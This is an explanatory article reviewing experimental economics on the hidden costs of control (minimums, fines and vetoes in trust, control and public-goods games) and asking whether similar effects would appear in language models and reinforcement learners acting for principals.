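# Whether human override or veto rights reduce the cooperativeness of learned agents

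## The question and the games used to study it

Organisations that let software agents act for them usually keep some power to step in. A person may have to approve the agent's actions, or may be able to cancel or replace them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found that most people lower their performance when the person they work for controls them by setting a minimum in advance. The question here is whether learned agents, meaning artificial agents whose behaviour comes from training, respond similarly. The two relevant kinds are language models, which produce text, and reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour to a numerical reward. The party such an agent acts for, and who may control it, is its principal.

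No published experiment appears to run the standard human control game on a learned agent, so an answer has to draw on experiments with people, the nearest experiments with language models, and reasoning about how these agents learn.

### A shared budget and a manager who can cancel

Suppose two firms share a warehouse and pay for its upkeep from a common budget. Each firm has an agent that divides 1,000 euros a month between the common budget and its own firm. Every 100 euros of upkeep saves each firm 70 euros, so transferring 100 euros leaves the paying firm 30 euros worse off but the two firms together 40 euros better off. The agents exchange messages about what they intend to pay. A manager at the first firm can cancel any transfer that firm's agent makes. Does the agent offer less to the common budget because the manager has this power?

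Companies are already testing similar arrangements. JP Morgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card have completed a simulated currency exchange in which one firm's agent made the request, according to a CNBC report cited in CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*. They plan a second phase for the first half of 2027, in which agents would negotiate agreements and settle payments with one another.

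The manager's power could take four forms. Say the agent has chosen to transfer 600 euros.

A veto is a right to block an action the agent has chosen. For example, a manager with a veto can cancel an agent's transfer of 600 euros but cannot send a different sum instead.

An override is a right to replace the agent's action with another. The manager can turn the 600 into 200, or into 900.

A minimum requirement is the least the agent must give or do, fixed in advance. If the manager sets it at 300, the agent may transfer anything from 300 to 1,000, and the manager has no further part in the decision.

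A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on the agent after it has acted. The agent can still choose any transfer from 0 to 1,000, but it is penalised for choosing one the manager dislikes. For a reinforcement learner, the penalty can be a deduction from its reward. It is less clear what would count as a penalty for a language model already in use. A message announcing a fine takes nothing from the model, and will affect its behaviour only if training has made it respond to such messages.

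Actual rules do not always separate these forms. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the overseers of a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control, which covers both veto and override. The stated aim is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the article does not mention how well the system cooperates with third parties. Under Google's protocol for agent payments, which IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes, the shopper either approves each purchase before it goes through, which is close to a veto, or signs price limits and other conditions in advance and lets the agent buy within them. A JP Morgan executive quoted by CryptoPotato gave the example of an agent with authority up to $5 million, where a rule acts as the veto by automatically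 rejecting larger requests.

If the agent's choices stay the same, a veto on transfers can only reduce the amount that reaches the common budget, and a minimum transfer can only increase it. That amount is therefore a poor measure of how control has affected the agent. A better measure is what the agent chooses within the range the control allows.

### Cooperativeness and obedience

Cooperativeness here means readiness to accept a loss or forgo a gain so that another party or the group does better. It differs from obedience, which is doing what one's overseer requires. An agent that must transfer at least 300 euros a month and transfers exactly 300 has obeyed fully but given nothing voluntarily. If it transferred 450 before the minimum was set, it has become less cooperative, though it obeys fully. Conversely, an agent that pays 900 euros into the common budget against its manager's instructions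 is cooperative towards the other firm but disobedient to its manager.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader notion. It defines the field by its aim of helping humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, which includes skills such as understanding and communication. An agent can be willing to cooperate but lack the skill to do so. In people, control affects the willingness to cooperate, so the narrower definition fits the question better.

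*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies mathematically the gap between serving a principal and cooperating with others. In its games, each human principal hands all decisions to one machine agent. The paper defines a control problem as an agent failing to act in line with its principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem as the agents failing to work well together. In the opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on its route gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both choose the same route, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, whereas splitting up would have given an average of 4. If the passengers value the routes exactly as the cars do, each car has served its own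 passenger as well as it could, given the other's choice, but the pair has still done worse than it might have.

The loss can be much larger than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in a two-player game with perfect control of both agents and only one equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone), the shortfall in average payoff can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the ideal and worst results. They also show that fixing any three of their four measures (individual and collective alignment, and individual and collective capability) still leaves the fourth free to take any value, depending on the game.

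These results establish that control and cooperation do not always go together. They do not show that more control causes less cooperation, and "control" in this model means that the agent acts on its principal's preferences, not that the principal has a right to intervene. The principals in the model cannot act at all. The paper leaves to future work the case where they can, which would include vetoes and overrides.

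### The trust game

Economists measure cooperativeness with games played for real money, and two of these games supply most of the evidence on control. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the original trust game in 1995. An anonymous sender and receiver each start with $10. The sender can pass any part of the $10 to the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back.

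Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, use the same structure with ten money units each. If the sender passes on all 10, the receiver gets 30 on top of the initial 10. A return of 20 leaves both players with 20. A return of nothing leaves the receiver with 40 and the sender with 0. If the sender passes on nothing in the first place, both keep their 10. In general, when the sender passes on *s* and the receiver returns *r*, the payoffs are

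sender: 10 − *s* + *r*
receiver: 10 + 3*s* − *r*

The two payoffs sum to 20 + 2*s*, so only the sender's choice increases the total, and the return determines how it is divided. The payoffs are equal when the receiver returns two-thirds of the tripled sum. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing.

People do not play that way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports that 30 of 32 senders in the 1995 experiment sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than the partner had sent. The amount returned measures cooperativeness here, because returning money costs receivers and, in a single anonymous round, earns them nothing.

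The sender's transfer measures what is usually called trust, which researchers often conflate with cooperation. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) criticizes earlier game-theoretic work for mostly equating trust with high levels of cooperation, and proposes defining trust as reduced monitoring of another agent's actions. By that definition, a manager who checks every transfer does not trust the agent, however generously the agent behaves.

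The game involves control when the sender has some power over the receiver. Fehr and Rockenbach let the sender name a desired return and decide, before the receiver moves, whether to fine the receiver 4 units for returning less. This sanction clearly distinguishes obedience from cooperativeness, because a purely selfish receiver would return up to 4 units to avoid the fine, so the threat cannot explain any amount returned above 4.

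In the trust game, the sender who threatens the fine also gains from the return. In the warehouse example, the manager holds the veto but the other firm benefits from the transfer. A result from the trust game applies to the warehouse example only if control by one party also lowers what the agent gives to another, and the game as it stands does not test that.

Researchers have also run the trust game on language models. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) keeps the $10 stake, the tripling and the free choice of how much to return. The language model plays the sender under an assigned human persona, and in games of several rounds the receiver's replies follow fixed patterns. The design includes no control, and it measures how much a model entrusts to someone but not how much it gives back.

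### The public-goods game

The second game concerns a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, use, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If *g* is a player's own contribution and *G* the total from all four, that player earns

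20 − *g* + 0.4*G*

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. A player who wants only to maximize their own earnings should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
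|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three, with a lone free-rider | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One alone | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

The lone free-rider's 44 is the 20 tokens kept plus 0.4 times the 60 tokens the others put in. The warehouse budget is the same game with two players and a return of 0.7 instead of 0.4.

In the public goods game, contributions measure cooperativeness, and the players have no principal. Fehr and Gächter add control through a second stage, in which players see what each member contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. This is a sanction by equals, which is quite different from a manager's veto. The game is useful for studying language models because it isolates contributions to a group. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses a repeated version instead of the trust game for that reason.

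### Four ways in which control could lower cooperation

If the warehouse agent offers 300 euros where it used to offer 600, the manager's new power could have produced the drop in any of these ways:

- Control can weaken a motive the agent had for cooperating, as when a person reads it as distrust and stops making an effort.
- Control can change the payoffs, because an offer that the manager will probably cancel achieves little even for an agent whose motives are the same as before.
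- Control during training can change what the agent learns, because a cancelled transfer never produces the good result that would have reinforced it.
- Control can make the agent's promises less credible to others, who know that someone else can undo whatever the agent agrees to.

Only the weakened motive is known from human subjects. The other three effects follow from reasoning about incentives and learning, without assuming that the agent minds being controlled. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the role of promises with a traffic example, in which one car may be willing to make room for another only if the second commits to moving along and not staying in its lane. If a passenger in the second car could override that commitment at any moment, the first car would have less reason to make room. The first car would then cooperate less, even though the second, which is under human control,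 would be as willing to cooperate as before.

Whether a learned agent has a motive that control could weaken depends on where its behaviour comes from. A reinforcement learner starts with more or less arbitrary behaviour and becomes more likely to repeat actions that are followed by higher reward. It cooperates if cooperating led to higher reward during training, and any override in that period is part of the experience it learns from. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, most of it by people, including a great deal about favours, grudges and distrustful bosses. Developers then refine it with example answers and often rewards, a stage that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as post-training. The model may reproduce the human reaction to control because that reaction is in the text, or post-training may have removed it.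 Once the model is in use, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed, so a veto can affect it only through the text of the current exchange, unless developers later train on a record of that exchange.

Most of the human evidence concerns minimums and fines rather than vetoes, and the difference could matter a good deal. A person who resents a minimum can give exactly the minimum, and a person who resents a fine can pay it and keep the rest. A veto leaves the agent free to offer anything but makes it uncertain whether the offer will count. This might offend less than a minimum does, or it might discourage more. Applying the results to vetoes therefore requires an inference even for people, and a further one for learned agents.

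## People give less when a minimum is imposed on them

Falk and Kosfeld's control game has two players, an agent and a principal. The agent starts with 120 units of money and the principal with nothing. The agent chooses a transfer *x*, which the experimenter doubles, so the payoffs are

agent: 120 − *x*
principal: 2*x*

Before the agent chooses how much to transfer, the principal decides whether to set a minimum of 10. The agent can transfer anything from 0 to 120 without the minimum, or from 10 to 120 with it. The principal has no other power, such as rewarding a large transfer or fining a small one.

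The transfer measures cooperativeness, because each unit the agent gives up earns the principal two. A transfer of 0 leaves the agent with 120 and the principal with nothing, and a transfer of 40 leaves both with 80. Setting the minimum is free, and a minimum of 10 guarantees the principal at least 20.

*Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an early draft of their 2006 paper, describes the version with a minimum of 10. The players were students at two universities in Zurich, 72 as principals and 72 as agents. They played once and earned about $19 on average. The instructions did not mention trust or distrust. Before learning the principal's decision, each agent chose how much to transfer if the principal set the minimum and how much to transfer if not. This method, which economists call the strategy method, lets them compare two choices by the same person, while most experiments can only compare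 the averages of different groups.

### What selfish and fair-minded agents would do

A selfish agent transfers as little as possible, which is 0 without the minimum and 10 with it. A principal who expects selfish agents should therefore always set the minimum.

Many people give money away in such games, and economists often explain this by a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the model of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player who is ahead loses an amount of satisfaction β for every unit of the lead. In the control game the agent's lead is 120 − 3*x* as long as *x* is below 40, so the agent's satisfaction is

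(120 − *x*) − β(120 − 3*x*)

Each further unit given reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and its lead by 3. Giving it is worthwhile if 3β is more than 1, so β must be above one-third. An agent with a higher β gives 40, and an agent with a lower one gives nothing. A minimum of 10 leaves the first agent at 40 and raises the second from 0 to 10. More flexible versions of the model allow transfers between 0 and 40, but even in those the minimum only raises transfers that would have been below it.

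If all agents were selfish or fair-minded in this sense, no one would give less because of the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld therefore describe a third type, the control-averse agent, who gives less when controlled. Their explanation is that a minimum of 10 helps the principal only if the agent would otherwise have given less than 10, so a principal who sets it shows the agent that they expect very little.

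### What the agents did

With the minimum of 10, the average transfer fell from 23.0 to 17.5. The 2006 paper adds treatments with minimums of 5 and 20.

| Minimum | Average transfer without control | Average transfer with control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −12.9 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | −1.3 |

The lowest minimum reduced the average transfer the most, by half. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) also reports that the share of agents who gave 5 or less rose in that treatment from about 20% to about 50%. With the minimum of 20, the average hardly changed.

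In the treatment with a minimum of 10, most agents gave less under control than when free, and only a minority behaved selfishly throughout. A large majority of the principals left their agents free and earned more by doing so. The principals who set the minimum expected lower transfers than the others, and both groups were roughly right. Every agent had answered for both cases, so the same people would have given more if left free, and the difference did not arise because suspicious principals happened to meet stingy agents.

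Another 36 pairs of students played a version in which the rules required a transfer of at least 10 and the principal made no decision. These agents had the same options and payoffs as agents whose principal had set the minimum, but they gave more. Some of the reduction in the main experiment therefore came from the principal's choice to impose the limit, rather than from the limit itself.

When Falk and Kosfeld asked the agents how they felt about control, most of those who had reacted badly to it said it was a sign of distrust and restricted their freedom to choose. The version in which the principal made no decision does not separate these two complaints, because neither applied. No principal had shown distrust, and the agents had never been able to give less than 10, so no one had taken that freedom from them.

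Falk and Kosfeld also cite David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, who recalled that General Electric guarded its tools and parts closely when he worked there in the late 1930s, and that many employees responded by stealing them. Hewlett-Packard later kept its own storerooms open. This is one man's recollection and proves little, but it describes the same reaction outside the laboratory.

### What a minimum enforces and what it costs

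A minimum can affect the average transfer in two ways. It forces some agents to give more, and it may lead others to give less than they would have given freely. The two effects can be separated as follows. Let *m* be the minimum, *v* what an agent gives when free, and *c* what the same agent gives under the minimum. Then, averaging over all agents,

enforced gain = average of (the larger of *v* and *m*) − average of *v*
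hidden cost = average of (the larger of *v* and *m*) − average of *c*
net effect = enforced gain − hidden cost

The larger of *v* and *m* is what an agent would give if the minimum had no effect on motivation.

In an invented example, three of ten agents give 0 when there is no minimum, four give 20 and three give 40, for an average of 20. Suppose that when a minimum is imposed, everyone who gave something cuts their transfer by 10, or by as much as the minimum allows.

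| Minimum | The three who freely give 0 | The four who freely give 20 | The three who freely give 40 | Average | Enforced gain | Hidden cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 7 | −5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 16 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 23 | 6 | 3 | +3 |

The agents' dislike of control is the same in every row, but the principal goes from a loss to a gain. A minimum of 20 makes the three selfish agents transfer more. It also prevents the four in the middle from cutting their transfers, so the hidden cost falls from 7 to 3. In this example, the principal breaks even at a minimum of just under 16.

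The averages in the real experiment follow a similar pattern, with the loss shrinking as the minimum rises. The published figures also allow an estimate of the hidden cost of the lowest minimum. About 20% of agents freely gave 5 or less, and the minimum could raise what each of them gave by at most 5 units, so it added at most about 1 unit to the average. The average nevertheless fell by 12.9, so the hidden cost was between about 13 and 14 units, more than half of what the agents gave freely.

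With the minimum of 20, the average fell by only 1.3, but the agents may still have reacted strongly. A large increase from those forced to give more may have offset a large decrease from the others.

Kessler and Leider use a simple check that avoids this problem. If a minimum of 4 only raises agents who would have given less up to 4, the share of agents giving 4 or less stays the same. If that share rises, some agents who would have given more than 4 must have dropped to the minimum.

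### How well the result has held up

Kessler and Leider distinguish the hidden cost from an "average cost of control," which arises only when the hidden cost exceeds the enforced gain, leaving the principal with less. Several later experiments did not find an average cost, but they generally found that some agents gave less under control.

One of these, by Petra Hagemann in 2007, is weak evidence against the original result. Her agents reduced their transfers by 5.3 units on average, almost the same as the 5.5 that Falk and Kosfeld found with the minimum of 10. But she had only 30 agents in each treatment, compared with their 72, so her experiment may have been too small to distinguish the effect from chance.

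*Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) poses a more serious challenge. It repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 on four samples of students, with 476 participants in all, and its results largely conflict with the original. Hidden costs appeared, but they were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. According to Kessler and Leider, control left principals worse off in some samples and better off in others.

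In sessions that supplemented their main experiment, Kessler and Leider ran a game much like the original Zurich one, with a minimum of 4, on 94 participants in the United States. The minimum had no clear effect on the average transfer, which fell from 16.4 to 14.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of agents giving 4 or less rose from 30% to 36%, which was only marginally significant. In Zurich, a minimum of 5 had cut the average transfer in half.

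The American participants played repeatedly with changing partners and chose their transfers after seeing the principal's decision, while the Zurich agents played once and answered for both cases in advance. Answering for both cases encourages people to compare them, which might exaggerate the difference between their answers. Kessler and Leider put more weight on their participants giving much less to begin with, 16.4 compared with 25.1, which left them less to withdraw.

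Suppose the agents in the invented example were less generous, with six of the ten freely giving 0, three giving 20 and one giving 40, for an average of 10. If they responded to control as before, a minimum of 10 would raise the average to 12, whereas the same minimum lowered the more generous group's average from 20 to 16. A minimum can therefore help the principal in one sample and hurt the principal in another, even if people in both dislike control equally.

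In their main experiment, Kessler and Leider made participants more generous by letting them agree informally on a transfer. Before each round, and before knowing who would be the agent, both players could propose that the agent transfer 40. If both proposed it, they had an agreement, but nothing enforced it. About 80% of participants proposed it in each round. Among pairs with an agreement, agents gave an average of 29.3 when the principal left them free and 23.6 when the principal set the minimum of 4. When Kessler and Leider compared each participant's own choices across rounds, the reduction was only about 3 units, but still clearly distinguishable from chance. Among pairs without an agreement, the minimum raised the average transfer.

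This supports their explanation, with two reservations. Pairs chose whether to make an agreement, so those that made one may differ from the others in more than their generosity. An agreement may also make control more insulting, because a principal who agrees on 40 and then sets a minimum of 4 casts doubt on a promise. No one had made a promise in the Zurich experiment.

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, could give a better estimate of the typical effect, but no one appears to have published one for the control game. The nearest is *Financial Incentives and Performance*, in which Cala, Havranek and colleagues collected 1,568 estimates of how financial incentives affect performance. They corrected these for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. The corrected effects for field experiments were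 zero or tiny. Paying for good work is different from imposing a minimum, so we can't infer from this how much a minimum reduces giving. But it is a reason not to treat the largest published figure, the halving of transfers in Zurich, as typical.

### Who sets the minimum, and for whom

In the original game, the principal sets the minimum alone, applies it only to the agent and keeps the proceeds. Several experiments have changed one or more of these features to see whether agents object to the minimum itself or to how it is imposed.

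Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, propose that people accept control more readily when they consider it legitimate. In their model, agents feel guilty if they give less than the principal expects. Setting a low minimum shows that the principal expects little, so an agent can give little without feeling guilty. If the principal has some other reason for setting the minimum, it reveals less about what the principal expects of a particular agent.

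The study compared three treatments. The first was a game like the original, with a minimum aimed at one particular agent. In the second, the minimum might apply to a computer player instead of a person, so the agent had less reason to take it personally. In the third, the minimum protected money that already belonged to the principal. The hidden cost was lower in the second and third treatments than in the first, as the model predicts.

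Kessler and Leider tested a related idea, procedural fairness, which concerns how people reach a decision rather than what they decide. Earlier research had found that people consider a procedure fairer if it treats everyone alike, if the decision-maker has no personal interest in the outcome, and if those affected have a say. The original control game has none of these features.

They therefore had 464 students play 20 rounds each under different procedures for imposing a minimum, which was always 4. In the baseline, the principal alone decided whether to set a minimum for the agent. In the "mutual minimum" treatment, one randomly chosen player decided before either knew who would be the agent, and the minimum applied to whoever became the agent. In the "consent" treatment, both players decided before knowing their roles, and the minimum applied only if both asked for it.

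Deciding earlier might by itself have changed how people reacted. To rule this out, Kessler and Leider ran another version in which one player decided before the roles were known, but the minimum could apply only to the other player. The results were close to the baseline, so they combined the two sets of results. The averages below are for pairs with an informal agreement to transfer 40.

| Procedure | Partner did not want the minimum | Partner wanted the minimum |
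|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one player sets it for the other | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Mutual minimum: one player sets it for both | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Consent: both must ask for it | 19.8 | 22.2 |

Kessler and Leider conclude that control backfires only when one player imposes it on the other. The comparison between the baseline and the consent treatment gives some support for this, but parts of their evidence are too weak for such a firm conclusion.

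The experiment does not establish whether making the minimum apply to both sides removes the hidden cost or only reduces it. Among pairs with an agreement, comparing each participant's own choices shows that agents gave 2.3 units less under the mutual minimum, not much smaller than the 3.1-unit reduction in the baseline. They were also less likely to give 40 or more. But when Kessler and Leider looked only at the procedure each group played first, the minimum raised transfers slightly. Across all pairs, including those without an agreement, it made almost no difference.

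In the consent treatment, agents gave an average of 22.2 units when their partner wanted the minimum and 19.8 when the partner did not. Part of this apparent benefit of control comes from agents reacting to a refusal. The 19.8 average is unusually low because it includes agents who had asked for the minimum themselves and whose partner had refused. These agents gave about 5.6 units less, perhaps because they took the refusal as a sign that the partner would have given little in their place. Pairs in which neither player asked for the minimum averaged 27.0, more than the 22.2 for agents whose partner wanted it. Participants who asked for a minimum may differ from those who did not, so this comparison does not show that mutual consent lowered transfers.

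*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* compares personal and impersonal control in a game with a principal, an agent and an investor. The principal controls the agent by limiting how far the agent can reciprocate towards the investor. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and the agent had the same financial interests. These costs were smaller when the restriction was a rule set in advance for all agents than when the principal imposed it on one agent directly.

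This game is closer to the warehouse example than the original is, because the warehouse manager also restricts what an agent does for someone else, the other firm. The result suggests that people can resent control over their dealings with a third party even when they have no conflict over money with their principal.

These experiments also help to choose between explanations of the hidden cost. Kessler and Leider discuss three theories, though they did not design their experiment to test them:

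- In Dirk Sliwka's theory, agents are unsure how generous people normally are, and take control by a better-informed principal as a sign that most people are selfish.
- In Ferdinand von Siemens's theory, agents return kindness for kindness, and reward principals who could have set a minimum but did not.
- In the theory of Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, people want others to think well of them, and care most about the opinion of generous people. A principal who sets a minimum seems selfish, so the agent has less reason to impress them.

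Sliwka's theory fits the experiment poorly, because the principals were students from the same pool as the agents and knew no more than the agents did about how people normally behave. Von Siemens's theory does not explain why people react less to a minimum that also applies to the person who sets it. Ellingsen and Johannesson's theory can explain this, because a selfish player who sets a minimum for both sides risks having to pay it, whereas a generous player would have given more anyway. Setting the minimum is therefore no longer a clear sign of selfishness.

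In all three theories, the agent infers something from the principal's decision and acts on that inference, so the effect of the same minimum can vary with why the agent thinks it was imposed. To respond the same way, a learned agent would have to do something like both steps, and experiments on people cannot show whether it does.

### When the effect is large, small or absent

Whether control is worthwhile depends strongly on how high the minimum is. Kessler and Leider ran further sessions with 94 participants in which the minimum was 10 instead of 4. Among pairs with an agreement in the baseline, the average transfer fell only slightly, from 29.5 without control to 28.2 with it. But the share of agents giving 40 or more fell from 57% to 46%, and the share giving 10 or less rose from 29% to 40%.

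With the minimum of 4, the share giving 40 or more fell by about the same amount, 11 percentage points. So agents who would have been generous seem to have reacted about as strongly to the higher minimum as to the lower one. The principals lost less with the higher minimum because it made everyone else give more.

A high minimum therefore protects the principal's income but may not preserve the agents' goodwill. Losing that goodwill would matter if the agents also did something for the principal that the minimum did not cover, such as passing on useful information. The control game has only one task, so it cannot measure losses on other tasks.

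People also differ in how they respond to a minimum. Kessler and Leider could compare how participants used control with how they reacted to it, because participants switched between the two roles. Participants who set the minimum in fewer than two-thirds of their rounds as principal gave about 6 units less when someone else set it, and their chance of giving 40 or more fell by 20 percentage points. Participants who set it more often hardly reacted.

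One possible reason is that people who resent control also hesitate to use it on others. Another is that some participants noticed its bad effects during the game and stopped using it. To distinguish these explanations, Kessler and Leider divided participants by their first decision as principal and looked only at what they did as agents in later rounds. The pattern was the same, which favours the first explanation.

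Principals did not learn to avoid control. In the baseline, they set the minimum more often in the second half of the rounds than in the first, even among pairs with an agreement, where doing so cost them money. They had little chance to learn otherwise, because a principal who sets the minimum and receives a transfer of 4 never sees what the agent would have given freely, and may conclude that the minimum was needed. In Zurich, by contrast, most principals chose not to set a minimum, without any practice.

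The human evidence therefore supports the hidden cost more firmly than it supports the claim that control leaves the principal worse off. The hidden cost is largest when one party alone sets a minimum for another who would otherwise have given a lot. It tends to be smaller when the minimum is a general rule or clearly serves a purpose other than guarding against that particular agent. It may disappear when both sides have to agree to the minimum, or when agents readily use control themselves. The principal loses on balance only if the minimum is also low compared with what agents would give freely.

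Suppose a human employee at the warehouse has been paying 600 euros a month into the common budget. If the manager sets a minimum of 50 euros for that employee alone, all the conditions for a loss are present, because the minimum requires very little and the employee can cut the payment by as much as 550 euros. If the two firms instead agree that each will pay at least 500 euros, the employee has less reason to take offence and can cut the payment by no more than 100 euros.

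## Fines and contracts in trust games, with people and with language models

In Falk and Kosfeld's control game, agents whose principal set no minimum always knew that the principal could have set one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether controlled agents gave less because they were controlled, or the others gave more because the principal had chosen not to control them. A trust game with fines can separate these explanations because some principals in it have no power to fine, so agents can't take the absence of a fine as restraint.

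### A fine threatened, unavailable or given up

Fehr and Rockenbach recruited 238 students in a lunch room at the University of Bonn. Each pair played once, anonymously and for money. In 24 pairs, the sender had no fine to use. In another 45, the sender could either threaten the receiver with the 4-unit fine for returning less than the desired amount or give up the fine. The receiver knew which the sender had chosen. The sender did not receive the fine.

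| | Fine unavailable | Fine threatened | Fine available but given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Sender's final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

On average, senders who threatened the fine ended with less than the 10 units they started with. A third of the receivers they threatened returned nothing, while every receiver whose sender had given up the fine returned something. Receivers who fell short and paid the fine returned 2.94 units on average, and at least half of them returned nothing, so they had not simply subtracted 4 units from a normal return.

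The renounced fine is the most informative condition. A receiver whose sender gave up the fine faces the same payoffs as one whose sender never had it, and both can keep everything without penalty. Someone who cares only about money, or only about how it ends up divided, has no reason to treat the two cases differently. If receivers return more after a renounced fine, they are responding to the sender's decision not to use it.

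Returns were 6.5 units lower under a threatened fine than under a renounced one. Compared with the condition in which no fine existed, they were 1.8 units lower under the threat and 4.7 units higher when the sender gave up the fine. The averages exaggerate this imbalance, because senders who gave up the fine had also passed on more, and receivers return more when they receive more. Measured as a share of the tripled sum, the threat lowered returns by about 10 percentage points from the no-fine level, and giving up the fine raised them by 7. Both effects seem to be present, but the evidence for the effect of giving up the fine comes from only 15 pairs.

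Receivers did not choose their senders, so the difference cannot come from generous receivers pairing up with trusting senders. The senders' other choices are a more serious complication, so Fehr and Rockenbach statistically held the amounts sent and requested constant when comparing threatened and renounced fines. The threat still lowered returns by 4.56 units.

The fine's effect depended heavily on how much the sender asked for. When senders asked for more than the equalising two-thirds, receivers returned 22% of the tripled sum if threatened with the fine and 60.1% if the sender gave it up. When senders asked for two-thirds or less, receivers returned 35.2% with the threat and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that a sanction destroys goodwill mainly when it serves an unfair demand. These percentages come from small groups, since only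 15 senders gave up the fine.

Fehr and Rockenbach showed the results to 50 new senders before they played, and 34 of them still threatened the fine, so ignorance does not explain why so many senders made a threat that lost them money. The researchers attribute the threats to a wish to punish cheats even at one's own expense.

### Whether it matters who makes the threat

A receiver may learn something about the sender from a threatened fine, and also stands to lose money by returning less than the sender asked for. In *When Punishment Fails*, Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) separated these two effects by assigning some of the threats at random. In 149 pairs, senders decided whether to threaten a $4 fine, as in Bonn. In another 117, the experimenters drew envelopes in front of the receivers to decide who would face the fine. These receivers knew that the senders would not learn about the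 fines until the game was over, so they could not take the threat as a sign of the sender's distrust.

The main analysis covers requests for two-thirds of the tripled sum or less, which the authors call fair. They call the fine severe if the sender asked for less than $8 and weak if the request was for $8 or more.

| Request and fine | Returned at least the amount requested | Returned something, but less than requested | Returned nothing |
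|---|---|---|---|
| Under $8, no threat | 23% | 57% | 19% |
| Under $8, severe threat | 69% | 8% | 22% |
| $8 or more, no threat | 25% | 51% | 25% |
| $8 or more, weak threat | 30% | about 25% | 46% |

Most receivers returned part of what the sender wanted when there was no threat of a fine, but few did when there was one. A severe fine made them more likely to return the full amount, while a weak one made many of them more likely to return nothing.

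It made little difference whether the sender or chance determined the threat. Under a weak fine, 43% of receivers returned nothing when the sender chose to threaten them, compared with 50% when the threat was decided by chance. Under a severe fine, 72% paid in full when the sender made the threat and 65% when chance did. Houser and colleagues conclude that a fine makes people see the decision as a question of what pays rather than what is right. Participants' written comments afterwards fit this interpretation, as receivers who faced no fine often mentioned avoiding guilt, while those who faced one were much more likely to mention earnings.

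This seems to contradict the Zurich finding that agents gave more when the rules set a minimum than when a principal did. The conflict with the Bonn result is smaller than it first appears, because Fehr and Rockenbach found their large effect among unfair requests, which Houser and colleagues mostly set aside. Only four of the senders who controlled the fine made an unfair request without a threat, too few to test whether giving up the fine makes people generous towards a greedy sender. For fair requests, neither experiment gives good evidence that the sender's intention matters, but Houser and colleagues compared only a few dozen receivers in each group, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

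The disagreement matters for learned agents because an agent must infer something about why the principal acted before it can react to distrust. If the price alone is enough to change behavior, the agent only needs to treat situations with a price differently from those without one. A language model could learn that habit from human writing more easily than it could learn to infer motives, since writing about fines and fees contains a lot of calculation.

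### How language models repay trust

A model has to show some voluntary cooperation before control can reduce it. In an early experiment, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave language models 53 detailed human personas and had them play the trust game as senders. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 typically passed on about 70% of its money, and also studies what receivers return.

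Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's chatbot Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender and receiver each started with 12 points, and the sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12. The models played single rounds, games of six rounds with the same partner, and games that could end early on the roll of a die. They played either without a persona or with an instruction to act as a selfish or an unselfish player.

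In the single-round game, the models without a persona sent about as much as people did. They differed more from people in what they returned and in how they behaved over several rounds. ChatGPT-4 trusted and repaid more than people, both without a persona and as an unselfish player. Claude and Bard were sometimes above the human level and sometimes below it. When told to be selfish, all three fell below the human level but still exchanged something. The persona affected behavior more than the model or the type of game did.

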